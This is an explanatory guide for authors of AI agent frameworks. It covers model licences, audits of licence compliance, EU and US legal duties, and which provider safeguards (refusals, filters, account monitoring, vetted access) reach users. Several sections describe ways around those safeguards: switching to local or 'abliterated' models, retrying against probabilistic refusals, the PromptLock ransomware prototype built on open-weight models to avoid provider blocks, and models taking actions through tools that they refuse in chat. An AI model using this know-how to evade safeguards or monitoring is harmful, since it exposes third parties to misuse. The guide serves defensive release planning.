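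Some licences restrict what a model may be used for. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) add a list of forbidden uses to an otherwise fairly open licence, and Meta's community licence for its Llama models refers to a separate acceptable use policy. Jewitt and colleagues list surveillance, military applications and generating misinformation as typical prohibited uses. These licences commonly require anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, to pass on the restrictions too.

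Some model licences also cover models trained on the original model's output. Under OpenRAIL-M, a widely used RAIL licence, a new model counts as a derivative if its makers trained it on text the original generated to make it perform similarly. They must then pass on the same list of forbidden uses.

Three model families available in 2026 show how much licences vary. Llama 3.1, which Dang and colleagues used in their deletion experiment, has Meta's community licence and use policy. The licence for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 depends on the model's size. The version with 7 billion weights is under Apache 2.0, but the version with 3 billion, which a user might pick to save memory, is under a research licence that rules out commercial use. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025 under Apache 2.0, with a usage policy that contains little more than a request to obey the law.

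The last example counts directly against the claim that restrictions carry over. Someone who switches a framework from OpenAI's hosted models to gpt-oss still uses an OpenAI model, but the agreement no longer includes the long list of forbidden uses.

Licence conditions may be legally stronger than terms of use. Jewitt and colleagues cite the American case *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, where the court treated open-source conditions as enforceable under copyright law, and a French appeal court that awarded substantial damages in 2024 for breaches of another open-source licence. They also cite Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, who argue that many restrictions in AI terms of use are legally weak by comparison. But those court cases concerned code written by people. It is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights, and if it doesn't, a use restriction on weights may be just another contract term.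 The owner also has to discover a breach before suing, which is hard when the model runs on someone else's computer.

### Naming a model or shipping its weights

Most frameworks include only a model's identifier, which the code uses to download the weights from a model-hosting site such as Hugging Face when a user runs it. The user therefore gets the weights and their licence from the original publisher. Because the authors distribute no weights, the conditions on redistribution mostly don't apply to them, but they still have to follow the licence when they run the model themselves.

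Releasing a framework with the model's weights included counts as redistributing the model. Authors may overlook that this also applies to a container image (a packaged copy of a whole working environment) with the model inside, or to a copy of the model that they compressed to fit on a laptop.

| What the release contains | MIT or Apache 2.0 | Llama 3.1 licence |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's name | Nothing to reproduce | The user accepts Meta's licence and use policy on getting the weights |
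| The weights, even inside a container | Licence text and existing notices | Meta's agreement, its notice file and the words "Built with Llama" |
| An adapter trained on the model | Licence text and notices are the safe choice | The same as for weights, and the adapter's name must begin with "Llama" |
| Run logs from the model | No condition on output | If someone trains a model on them and releases it, its name must begin with "Llama" |

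The entries for adapters are the least certain. An adapter contains new weights and no copy of the original ones, so one could argue that it isn't a modified version of the model. But it is useless without the model, and adding a licence file takes almost no effort.

Authors also have to license their own work. A single MIT file at the top of a repository gives permission for the authors' code but doesn't remove Meta's conditions from a set of weights in the next folder, and a user who sees only that file may well assume that no such conditions apply. The simplest solution is a separate licence file for each part of the release.

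### Two audits of licences in practice

James Jewitt and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada have checked on a large scale whether a model's licence conditions are passed on to the software that uses it. For the first audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), they collected the licence labels of about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face. They then searched Python code on GitHub, a site where developers publish software, for the names of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes".

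A model's name in a comment doesn't prove that the program uses it, so the researchers analysed the structure of each file and looked for commands that load or run a model. This left 136,375 projects that used 6,999 different models. The 1.6 million figure therefore describes the collection of labels, and the results on applications come from about 7,000 popular models.

Next, they extracted the projects' licences and compared them with the models' licences, using a table of compatible and incompatible pairs. Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 128,568 (35.5%) had conflicting licences, usually because a project with a permissive licence used a model with a restrictive one. Projects were least likely to keep licences written specifically for AI models, which list forbidden uses. Only 0.4% of the projects that used models with these licences had a licence of the same kind.

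The 35.5% depends heavily on one rule. Jewitt and colleagues interpret AI-specific licences as requiring applications to include the model's terms, even if their own code is under another licence. Of the 128,568 conflicts, 109,214 are between an AI-specific licence and a permissive project licence. Without them, the rate would be 5.3%. The researchers also tried two other tables of compatible licences, which don't reflect these AI-specific terms in the same way, and got rates of 3.2% and 1.1%.

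The rule makes good sense for a project that ships the weights. It is harder to defend for one that only names the model, and the audit found its projects by looking for exactly that, code that refers to a model by name. Under the Llama 3.1 licence, for instance, the duty to provide a copy of the agreement applies to people who distribute the model or a product that contains it. Many of the 35.5% may therefore have broken no licence at all. (The team also estimates that 86.4% of the conflicts would disappear if the projects chose a different licence, so most of the real ones are easy to repair.)

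The audit is only indirect evidence about misuse, because Jewitt and colleagues didn't look at what people did with the software, and finding a licence file is unlikely to stop someone who uses a model for surveillance. But the result does undermine the common assumption that the original restrictions carry over. Authors who give this answer are relying on users to know about the restrictions, and the projects in the audit almost never included them in their own licences.

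In the team's preliminary figures, 81.5% of projects that call a proprietary model through an API had a permissive licence. This isn't a breach in itself, because the licence covers the code and the provider's contract covers the service. But it means the licence file in most of these projects doesn't mention the provider's restrictions.

The second audit examines whether people follow even the light conditions of permissive licences. In 2026, Jewitt and colleagues traced 124,278 supply chains, each leading from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. They left out applications with no GitHub stars, to exclude toy projects. Only 3.2% of the 4,077 models in fully permissive chains came with both the full licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications in those chains.

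Large companies did no better with their models and datasets. Among 462 items from 15 prominent organisations, 7 had both documents. Of the applications in the study, 907 use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a model whose page lacks the full licence text, so their developers could not have copied the text from there.

The team checked whether applications keep a model's copyright notice when there is one. It looked at the few models with complete paperwork and found 2,104 links between them and applications that use them. The application kept the notice in 121 of those links, or 5.75%. That percentage applies only to these links, not to all 124,278 chains.

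The true rate may be somewhat higher. The researchers searched only files whose names suggested a licence, notice or readme, and in a test on 380 applications this method missed every licence in 15% of them. They would also have counted a rephrased notice as missing. Neither problem could plausibly raise 5.75% to a good rate. A more serious doubt, which also applies to the first audit, is that an application that downloads a model by name distributes no copy, so its developers may not have to include a notice.

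The 5.75% figure is almost irrelevant to misuse, because MIT, Apache 2.0 and the similar BSD licence don't forbid any uses, so omitting the notice removes no restriction on malicious users. A missing notice can still make it harder to work out which model a system uses and where it came from, which is useful information when someone discovers a flaw in the model. Reviewers who see the figure in a discussion of safeguards should treat it as a finding about attribution.

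### What the example framework should name, link and date

Suppose the example framework's hosted model is Claude, its local option is Llama 3.1, and the authors ran their experiments in April 2026 and release the files in December. For their own runs, they should name the exact Claude model, state that they used the API, and link the commercial terms and usage policy that were in force in April. The current usage policy took effect in November, so they should link the previous version, which Anthropic links from the policy's page. They should also save a copy, because web addresses change.

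The current policy applies to new users, so the installation guide should link to it and give its date. Anthropic can change its commercial terms on 30 days' notice, and the dated link lets later readers check whether the authors' description is out of date. The guide should also tell users to get their own API key and not to connect a consumer subscription.

The guide should also explain, next to the setting that switches to the local model, that requests sent to Llama fall under Meta's licence and use policy rather than Anthropic's policy. If the authors offer a container image, they should leave out the weights or include Meta's documents. All of this fits in half a page, and most of it also answers question 12 on the NeurIPS form, about credit and terms for existing assets.

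An MIT licence for the whole repository would appear to let users do anything with the 2,000 run logs, including train a model on them, although the authors can't train on them without Anthropic's permission. The authors should exclude the logs from the MIT licence and put a notice in the folder that names the model, gives the dates of the runs and mentions the training ban. If they want other people to train on the logs, they should ask Anthropic for permission first.

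A notice alone may not bind people who haven't agreed to it, partly because text written by a model may not be protected by copyright. A download page that requires people to accept the conditions first would create an agreement, though it would slightly inconvenience honest readers. Researchers could also publish only the logs that their results depend on and give hashes for the rest, as Li did with model responses.

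Regenerating the logs with a model licensed under Apache 2.0, which places no conditions on output, would settle the contractual question. But it would increase the risk of subliminal learning, since users could then use the logs to train the same model that generated them. For logs that serve only as evidence for a paper, keeping the originals with a clear notice is probably better.

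## Check which legal duties fall on the authors

A law can apply to authors even if they haven't accepted a contract or licence. The most important one for framework authors is the European Union's AI Act, which covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. Its duties are separate from a conference's requirements, so NeurIPS can ask about safeguards that aren't legally required, and authors who satisfy its reviewers may still have legal duties to meet.

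The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 with a regulation called the Digital Omnibus. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the exemptions for research and open-source software kept their old wording. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for many high-risk systems were postponed to 2027 and 2028. The Omnibus also added two bans that matter to authors who work with images.

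### Models, systems and their providers

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a language model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

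The current text of the AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or decisions. Wernick and Meding (2025) point out in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that combining a model with something as simple as a user interface is enough to create an AI system.

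The example framework is therefore an AI system once someone connects it to a model. Its authors could argue that the code alone isn't one because it can't infer anything without a model, but that argument is weak for code that calls a hosted model by default. A stored skill that renames photographs follows fixed steps and infers nothing, so it probably isn't an AI system. The skill that gathers passwords is the most dangerous file in the release, but it also follows fixed steps and infers nothing, so the AI Act probably doesn't regulate it.

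People become providers under the Act when they develop a model or system and place it on the market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. They can also become system providers by putting a system into service, which means supplying it directly for first use or using it themselves. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that trains a model and offers it in the EU is the model's provider, and someone who builds that model into a system and supplies the system may be the system's provider. The example framework's authors are at most system providers.

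When a developer outside the EU has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU, the Commission treats anyone who builds the model into a system and supplies that system there as the provider of the model too. Authors who list the models their framework supports should check each licence for such an exclusion.

### The exemption for scientific research

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. These exemptions should cover the authors' own experiments, but it is harder to say whether they cover publication.

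Wernick and Meding argue that posting a system on a site like GitHub may fall outside both exemptions. Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market, and a free download can count as placing it on the market. They also doubt that uploading files is part of research in the ordinary sense, even though conferences encourage it.

The best reply is that the Act defines market supply as supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and a university team that posts its code once, alongside a paper, is hardly running a business. Wernick and Meding answer that commercial activity has a broad meaning in EU product law. Authorities consider how regularly someone supplies a product and with what intentions. Even a non-profit organisation can engage in commercial activity, although occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists don't count. Wernick and Meding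 also cite the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero, who considers the Act largely inapplicable to research.

The non-commercial argument seems stronger for a one-off academic release. It is much weaker for a company's research lab, particularly if the code promotes something the company sells. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Wernick and Meding advise researchers to publish models instead of systems, because the duties for high-risk uses apply to systems. Framework authors can't do this, since they release everything except the model. Wernick and Meding also advise stating a research purpose and ruling out high-risk uses, which is worthwhile for framework authors because the Act determines a system's intended purpose partly from its instructions and promotional material. But their suggestion to restrict access and use to research could disqualify framework authors from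 the other exemption.

### The exemption for open-source systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 (prohibited practices) or Article 50 (transparency). The Commission's guidelines on models do not accept a research-only licence as free and open-source, and the same reading would probably apply to systems. It is safer to state the research purpose in the readme file and keep an ordinary licence such as MIT for the code.

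High-risk uses include hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A framework for everyday computing tasks is not intended for any of these, even if one of its 400 skills ranks job applicants. A web page that recommends it to recruiters could change that. If another company later adapts the framework for recruitment, that company should take on the provider's duties. Article 25(4) also exempts developers of open-source components from having to supply technical information to the maker of a high-risk product. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists this among the exemptions for open-source work.

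The new bans in Article 5 cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Someone can breach them without intending such output if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical changes and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to reliably prevent it. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) give refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters and usage restrictions as examples of safeguards.

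Releasing a photo-editing framework that lets users switch to an unfiltered local model could lead to serious legal trouble. The usual claim that a system inherits its safeguards from the original provider probably wouldn't help, because the provider's usage policy alone doesn't reliably prevent misuse.

Article 50 affects many more frameworks. It requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a machine-readable way, with some exceptions. These duties have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. inno3's *Open Source and AI* describes the exclusion of open-source systems as largely formal. Article 50 gives that view some support, since many systems built on language models generate text.

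The first duty is trivial for the example framework because anyone who installs it knows that it calls a language model. The authors should read the Commission's separate guidelines on Article 50 before deciding whether the programs the framework writes need a mark.

### When modifying a model makes someone its provider

Someone who changes an existing general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified version. The Commission says this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models). Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

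Suppose the example framework's authors also trained an adapter on their 2,000 run logs. If each log has 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) and the training goes through them three times, that is 60 million tokens. The guidelines' estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For a model with 8 billion weights, training the adapter would take about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³. The adapter's training compute would be about 80,000 times below the threshold.

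When authors can't find or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. Training the adapter would still take less than a ten-thousandth of the lower figure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly describes modifiers who become providers as exceptional cases. Even then, their duties cover only the modification, unless the original model has systemic risk.

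Prompts, code and stored skills involve no training, so they use none of this allowance. That is convenient for framework authors but a little odd, because tools can greatly expand what a model can do without changing its weights. Lawyers writing for Technology's Legal Edge noted that the guidelines are not very specific about what counts as a significant change (*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

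### Applying the tests to three kinds of release

| | Code with the paper | Public demonstration | Paid product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research exemption | Covers the experiments; publication is in dispute | Doubtful once strangers use it for their own purposes | No |
| Open-source exemption | Yes, with the three exceptions | Doubtful, because visitors use a service and receive no copy | Probably not if users have to pay |
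| Provider of the model? | No | No | No |
| Likely duties | Few, mainly under Article 50 | A notice that visitors are using AI, and perhaps marked output | Those of a system provider, with many more if the use is high-risk |

The demonstration is the hardest to classify. A university that runs one for free can still argue that this isn't commercial activity. But if the authors use it to study how the system performs for real users, they may be testing in real-world conditions, which Article 2(8) doesn't exempt. Adding a notice to the page takes almost no effort, so the authors have little reason to rely on the exemption.

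The Commission's guidelines on models are again the best clue to how the Act treats the paid product. A provider loses the open-source exemption if it charges for access or offers the model only on its own site with advertising, but it may sell optional support alongside a free download. The authors could probably do the same with the framework. If they sell the framework itself, they should assume that the Act applies, including its light duty to help their staff understand AI.

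### What model providers must tell framework authors

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to people who intend to build systems on them. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those people to meet their own duties, and it must include the acceptable use policy. The Act also lets system providers complain to the Commission's AI Office if a model provider breaks the rules.

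Providers of open-weight models are exempt from this documentation requirement if the licence is free and open-source and the model has no systemic risk, but they must still publish information on the model's inputs, outputs, capabilities, limitations and integration. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, so documentation for an older model like Llama 3.1 may still be incomplete.

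Framework authors can reasonably rely on the documentation for what the model is meant to do and where it tends to fail, but not for how it behaves inside their framework, which the model's provider has probably never seen. The provider also has to record how it tested the model and what it found, but it only has to give that record to regulators who request it, not to framework authors.

### Product liability

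The Commission's guidelines don't apply to liability law, so a release that is exempt from the AI Act needs a separate liability check. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but they generally have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm.

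The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. The example framework's code, which a university team released with a paper, should therefore be exempt. The recitals also treat "mere source code" as information, not a product, but authors can rely on this less for scripts that run exactly as published. If a company builds the free code into something it sells, the company, not the authors, is liable for the result.

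If a defective skill in a paid version deleted a customer's family photographs, however, the authors could owe compensation. A "no warranty" clause in the licence would not protect them against the customer's claim under the directive. Supplying software in exchange for personal data also counts as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Ordinary national negligence rules still apply to everyone, including people who write free code.

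### State laws and federal bills in the United States

American states have focused on the companies that train the largest models. In June, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) counted three state laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53 covers developers who have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also applies its revenue test only to "large" frontier developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

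A team that calls such a model through an API has not trained it, so these laws don't apply to the example framework. It is less clear whether they apply to fine-tuning, because California adds the computing power used for later modifications to that of the original training run. Someone who makes even a tiny adjustment to an open-weight model above the threshold might therefore need legal advice, although the EU's one-third test would clearly exclude them.

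*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which is law. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations without binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

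The main duties in these proposals would probably not apply to framework authors, since they concern the development and release of advanced models. When the original FRONTIER Act appeared in July, one of its sponsors described its targets as a "handful of companies", as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But the bill has since changed, and whether the duties apply will depend on exactly how each proposal defines a developer.

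The SAFE AI Act's liability rule deserves the closest reading. Hashim and colleagues report that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a hosted model running in the example framework breaks into a stranger's server, lawmakers would have to decide whether the framework's authors share the liability, since the model generates the command but the framework enables it to act. Even if the authors aren't liable, a model provider that has to pay might try to recover the money from its customers by contract.

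## Trace which provider safeguards reach the user

Providers have technical safeguards that can block a request, whereas contracts and laws can only forbid misuse. Authors usually mean these technical safeguards when they write that their system inherits the provider's protections. How many reach the user depends mostly on where they run. Some are part of the model's weights, while others run on servers that a framework may never contact.

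### Where the safeguards run

A provider can start before training, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. A model that has seen little about attacking computers tends to be worse at it wherever it runs, and no setting in a framework can put the knowledge back. (A framework with a web search tool can look some of it up, though.)

Trained refusals are in the weights too. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* gives stealing credentials as an example of a clearly malicious request that the company trains its models to refuse. Refusal is a learned tendency, so the same model may decline a request on one attempt and accept it on the next.

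Filters check requests and answers on the provider's servers, outside the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes one common kind, the classifier, as a small AI system that detects harmful requests or answers and stops the model from responding. In July 2026 Anthropic added a classifier to Claude Fable 5 to block a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. It stopped the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic sends blocked requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. A framework that writes code could change models partway through a run, so authors should record which model gave each answer.

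The provider also monitors accounts for patterns across many requests. This works only if the provider can tell which requests come from the same customer. If it finds misuse, it can warn the customer, suspend the account or close it. OpenAI lets customers appeal a temporary suspension and may close an account permanently for repeated misuse.

Under vetted access, a provider keeps strict safeguards on the version of a model it sells to everyone and offers a less restricted version to people who prove who they are and why they need it. For instance, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, customers in the highest tiers of OpenAI's cyber defence program can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which blocks fewer requests for security work that could also help an attacker.

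### The same model with different safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic says that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow it to offer Fable to all users (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mythos lacks those safeguards (Gangwar, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, 2026), and organizations have to apply for it through verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

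The name of the underlying model alone therefore doesn't show which safeguards apply. A security lab with access to Mythos might build a framework, find that it writes attack code without refusing, and release it to people who only have Fable. The lab's tests would then overstate the risk from those people. Tests with Fable could understate the risk, because an approved organization might run the same framework with Mythos, although Anthropic has at least vetted that organization.

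Moonshot, a Chinese AI lab, built a safeguard into the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026, by removing cyberattack-related material from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%.

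The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but it still solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. The rest of the new training added far more hacking ability than the cuts removed, so an attacker would still much prefer the new model.

One advantage of removing the material over using Anthropic's classifier is that the effect remains when someone downloads the model. Moonshot made its cuts before publishing the new weights, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) confirms, so they apply to every copy. Refusals would also remain after a download, but Moonshot couldn't rely on them. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 and found that it helped with offensive hacking tasks and that its safeguards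 didn't block them.

### What survives in each way of running a framework

In the table, "yes" means that a safeguard still operates, which doesn't guarantee that it works well.

| Way of running the framework | Training data left out | Trained refusals | Filters | Account monitoring | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own service | Yes | Yes | Yes, but some depend on the interface | Yes | Yes |
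| Reseller or gateway | Yes | Yes | Partly; a reseller may use its own | Partly; the provider may not know who the user is | Yes, sometimes with extra limits |
| Local open-weight model | Yes | Yes, until someone trains them away | No | No | No |
| Further-trained copy | Partly; new training can restore the material | Partly; new training can weaken them | Only if the provider hosts the copy | Only if the provider hosts the copy | Only if the provider hosts the copy |
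| Several models together | Partly; another model may know the material | Each model has its own | Only for the hosted models | Only for the hosted models | Only for the hosted models |

Even on a provider's own service, the safeguards that apply can depend on the interface. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring can block a request in the middle of a task, and developers are then supposed to stop any further actions in that conversation. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, this system doesn't cover requests sent through Chat Completions, one of the company's interfaces, although other safety checks still do. Many frameworks use Chat Completions because other providers' services and local models often accept the same format, which makes models easy to swap. Users of these frameworks can therefore lack misalignment monitoring even when they are still using OpenAI's models.

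A company that resells another company's model through its own cloud service may add its own filters, as Microsoft does for OpenAI's models on Azure. According to Microsoft's *Default safety policies*, Azure by default blocks requests and answers that exceed a severity threshold in categories such as violence and self-harm, but customers can configure all of these filters. Two people who use the same model through Azure may therefore have different filters, so a reviewer who knows only that a system uses Azure can't tell which filters apply. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI may also limit its less restricted models on other companies' platforms because it has less information there about who is using them and why.

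A gateway takes requests through one account and passes them on to several providers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how a provider can still tell users apart. The developer sets an identifier for each user, and Vercel forwards it to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Without one, the provider may act against the whole team's traffic because of one user. If the first model fails, Vercel's gateway can send the request and its identifier to a second model. The refusals and filters then come from the second model and its provider.

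Further training can undo the safeguards in the weights. People publish copies of open-weight models with most of the refusals removed, often under the label "abliterated", and a framework can load one as easily as the original. If the provider offers further training as a service and hosts the resulting model, the provider's filters and account monitoring can still work.

Safeguards on several models don't necessarily protect the combination, because each provider can restrict only its own model's part of the work.

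### What one setting removes

Suppose again that the example framework calls Claude by default, this time Fable 5.2, and offers Llama 3.1 as its local option. A user asks for a program that collects the saved passwords of everyone who uses a shared computer and sends them to an outside address. With the default setting, the model may refuse, and Anthropic's filters may block the request. If the user keeps trying, Anthropic can also suspend the account.

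After the user changes the setting, the filters, account monitoring and vetting are gone, and only Llama's own training can prevent an answer. Meta made its own decisions about training data and refusals, so none of Anthropic's technical safeguards remain. The statement that "the provider's safeguards apply" would still be true in a sense, but it would refer to a different provider with fewer safeguards.

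Refusals are also less effective without account monitoring. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. On a hosted service, the refused attempts could lead to a warning or a ban. On a local machine, nobody monitors the attempts, and the user pays only for electricity.

The same setting could also load an abliterated copy of Llama, because the framework requires only a model name. Deleting the setting would be at most a modest obstacle, since anyone who can program can edit the code to call a local model. The authors can still make clear that Anthropic's safeguards apply only to requests that the framework sends to Claude.

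### How OpenAI warns and blocks users

OpenAI's developer documentation is unusually specific about account monitoring. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it added a process to stop people from getting hazardous information, and it describes the steps as follows.

1. OpenAI classifies each request by its level of risk.
2. If an organization's requests repeatedly reach a high level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email.
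3. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organization loses access to the model.

OpenAI offers safety identifiers so that it doesn't have to block a whole organization (the customer's account, which a research group may share) for what one person did. A safety identifier is a string that the framework sends with each request to show which end user it came from. Developers should use a hash of the user's email address or username, so that OpenAI can recognise a returning user without learning who it is.

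If a user may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can hold back the answer while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the user's identifier, and every later request with that identifier returns an error. OpenAI can't currently unblock identifiers, so a user blocked by mistake stays blocked unless the developer gives them a new one. Developers also have to prevent blocked users from opening a new account.

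The identifiers have narrower uses than their name suggests. OpenAI currently mentions blocking them for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, and says the criteria may change. A user who asks the example framework for a password stealer might not trigger such a block, though the request breaks other rules and could still put the account at risk. The identifiers also don't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces or between sessions, so the framework has to send them each time.

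Suppose the authors switch the example framework's hosted model to one of OpenAI's and put a public demonstration online, using their own API key and sending no identifiers for individual users. In the first week 500 people try it, and one of them keeps asking how to make a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI sees a single customer who keeps asking about pathogens. The authors get a warning email but can't tell which visitor caused it unless they kept their own records. If nobody reads the email and the requests continue, the organization loses access to the model. The demonstration then stops working for the other 499 visitors, as do any experiments the group runs from the same account.

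With identifiers, OpenAI could block the one visitor without affecting anyone else. Oddly, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends them for products with individual users but doesn't require them. For visitors who haven't logged in, it suggests sending a session ID. This helps somewhat, but a new visit usually creates a new session, so a blocked person could probably return by opening another browser window.

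Requiring visitors to log in makes this harder, and OpenAI suggests linking the login to an existing account such as Gmail. It says asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further, but few people will provide a credit card to try a research project. If each person runs the framework with their own API key, as the example framework's installation guide should require, identifiers are mostly unnecessary because OpenAI can already tell the accounts apart.

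### The New York University ransomware prototype

In August 2025 the security firm ESET found a new piece of ransomware, software that encrypts or steals files to extort money. It had been uploaded to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs. The ransomware contained written instructions for an open-weight OpenAI model, which then produced the harmful code. ESET named it PromptLock and considered it a proof of concept.

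Researchers at New York University created the program while studying whether such an attack was feasible. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* reports that they had uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the upload did not clearly identify the program as academic work and that the program did not function outside the laboratory.

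Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) write in *Ransomware 3.0* that they released no usable ransomware samples. That may be literally true if the program worked only in their laboratory, but ESET was able to obtain and analyse it after the team uploaded it. The team withheld many other artifacts, including scripts and the requests it sent to the model, because it feared that attackers could use them. It evidently did not consider uploading the program for a routine test to be a release. Authors making an inventory should therefore include anything they have uploaded to an outside service, even if it was never part of the package for readers.

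Raz and colleagues chose open-weight models partly to avoid the provider's safeguards. They explain that hosted services block requests related to ransomware and respond by revoking keys or suspending accounts, which is evidence that these safeguards can hinder a harmful project. None of them applied to the prototype, because the team ran the model on rented hardware.

The only remaining safeguard was the refusal behavior trained into the weights, which varied by model and by step. The larger of the two OpenAI models refused between 68% and 86% of the requests at one step, depending on the kind of computer under attack, but no more than 20% at any other step. The smaller model refused no requests. The team reports that the success rate stayed high despite the refusals.

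Hosted services don't prevent every attack of this kind. CyberScoop also reports that, in the same month, Anthropic revealed that a criminal had used Claude for data theft and extortion against at least 17 organizations. So account monitoring can detect misuse too late to protect the first victims. But Anthropic did discover the criminal, and a provider that discovers misuse can cut off the account. The university's prototype was discovered only because its makers had uploaded it, which Raz called "a stroke of luck".

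### When providers change safeguards or withdraw models

A provider can change its safeguards without changing the model or its name, so a description of them that is correct at release may be wrong a month later.

For example, access to Claude Fable 5 and the model's safeguards both changed in the summer of 2026. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The models returned on July 1, with the new classifier on Fable 5. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

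A paper from July that relied on the biology blocks would have been out of date by mid-August, even though nobody had changed the framework. Its authors could have reduced the problem by stating when they checked the safeguards, as they should already do for the provider's terms.

Nobody can misuse a hosted model after it is withdrawn, but people who depend on a framework will look for another way to run it. In the example framework, the easiest way is to switch to the local model, so a withdrawal the government ordered for safety reasons could push users towards the option with the fewest safeguards. The authors can make this less likely by recommending a second hosted model as the replacement. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, and users who switched to one of them would have kept a provider's filters and account monitoring.

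## Test whether refusals hold once the model has tools

When a framework runs on a local model, the model's trained refusals may be the only safeguard left. Most evidence that models refuse harmful requests comes from chat, where a model can only write text. A framework also gives the model tools to act with, and several groups found in 2026 that models often use tools to do things they refuse to help with in chat.

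Training probably explains part of this. Developers teach models to refuse mainly by rating written answers, so models get a lot of practice at declining in prose and less at withholding a tool call. Frameworks add to the problem because a single reply can contain both text and a tool call, and a typical framework carries out the call regardless of the text.

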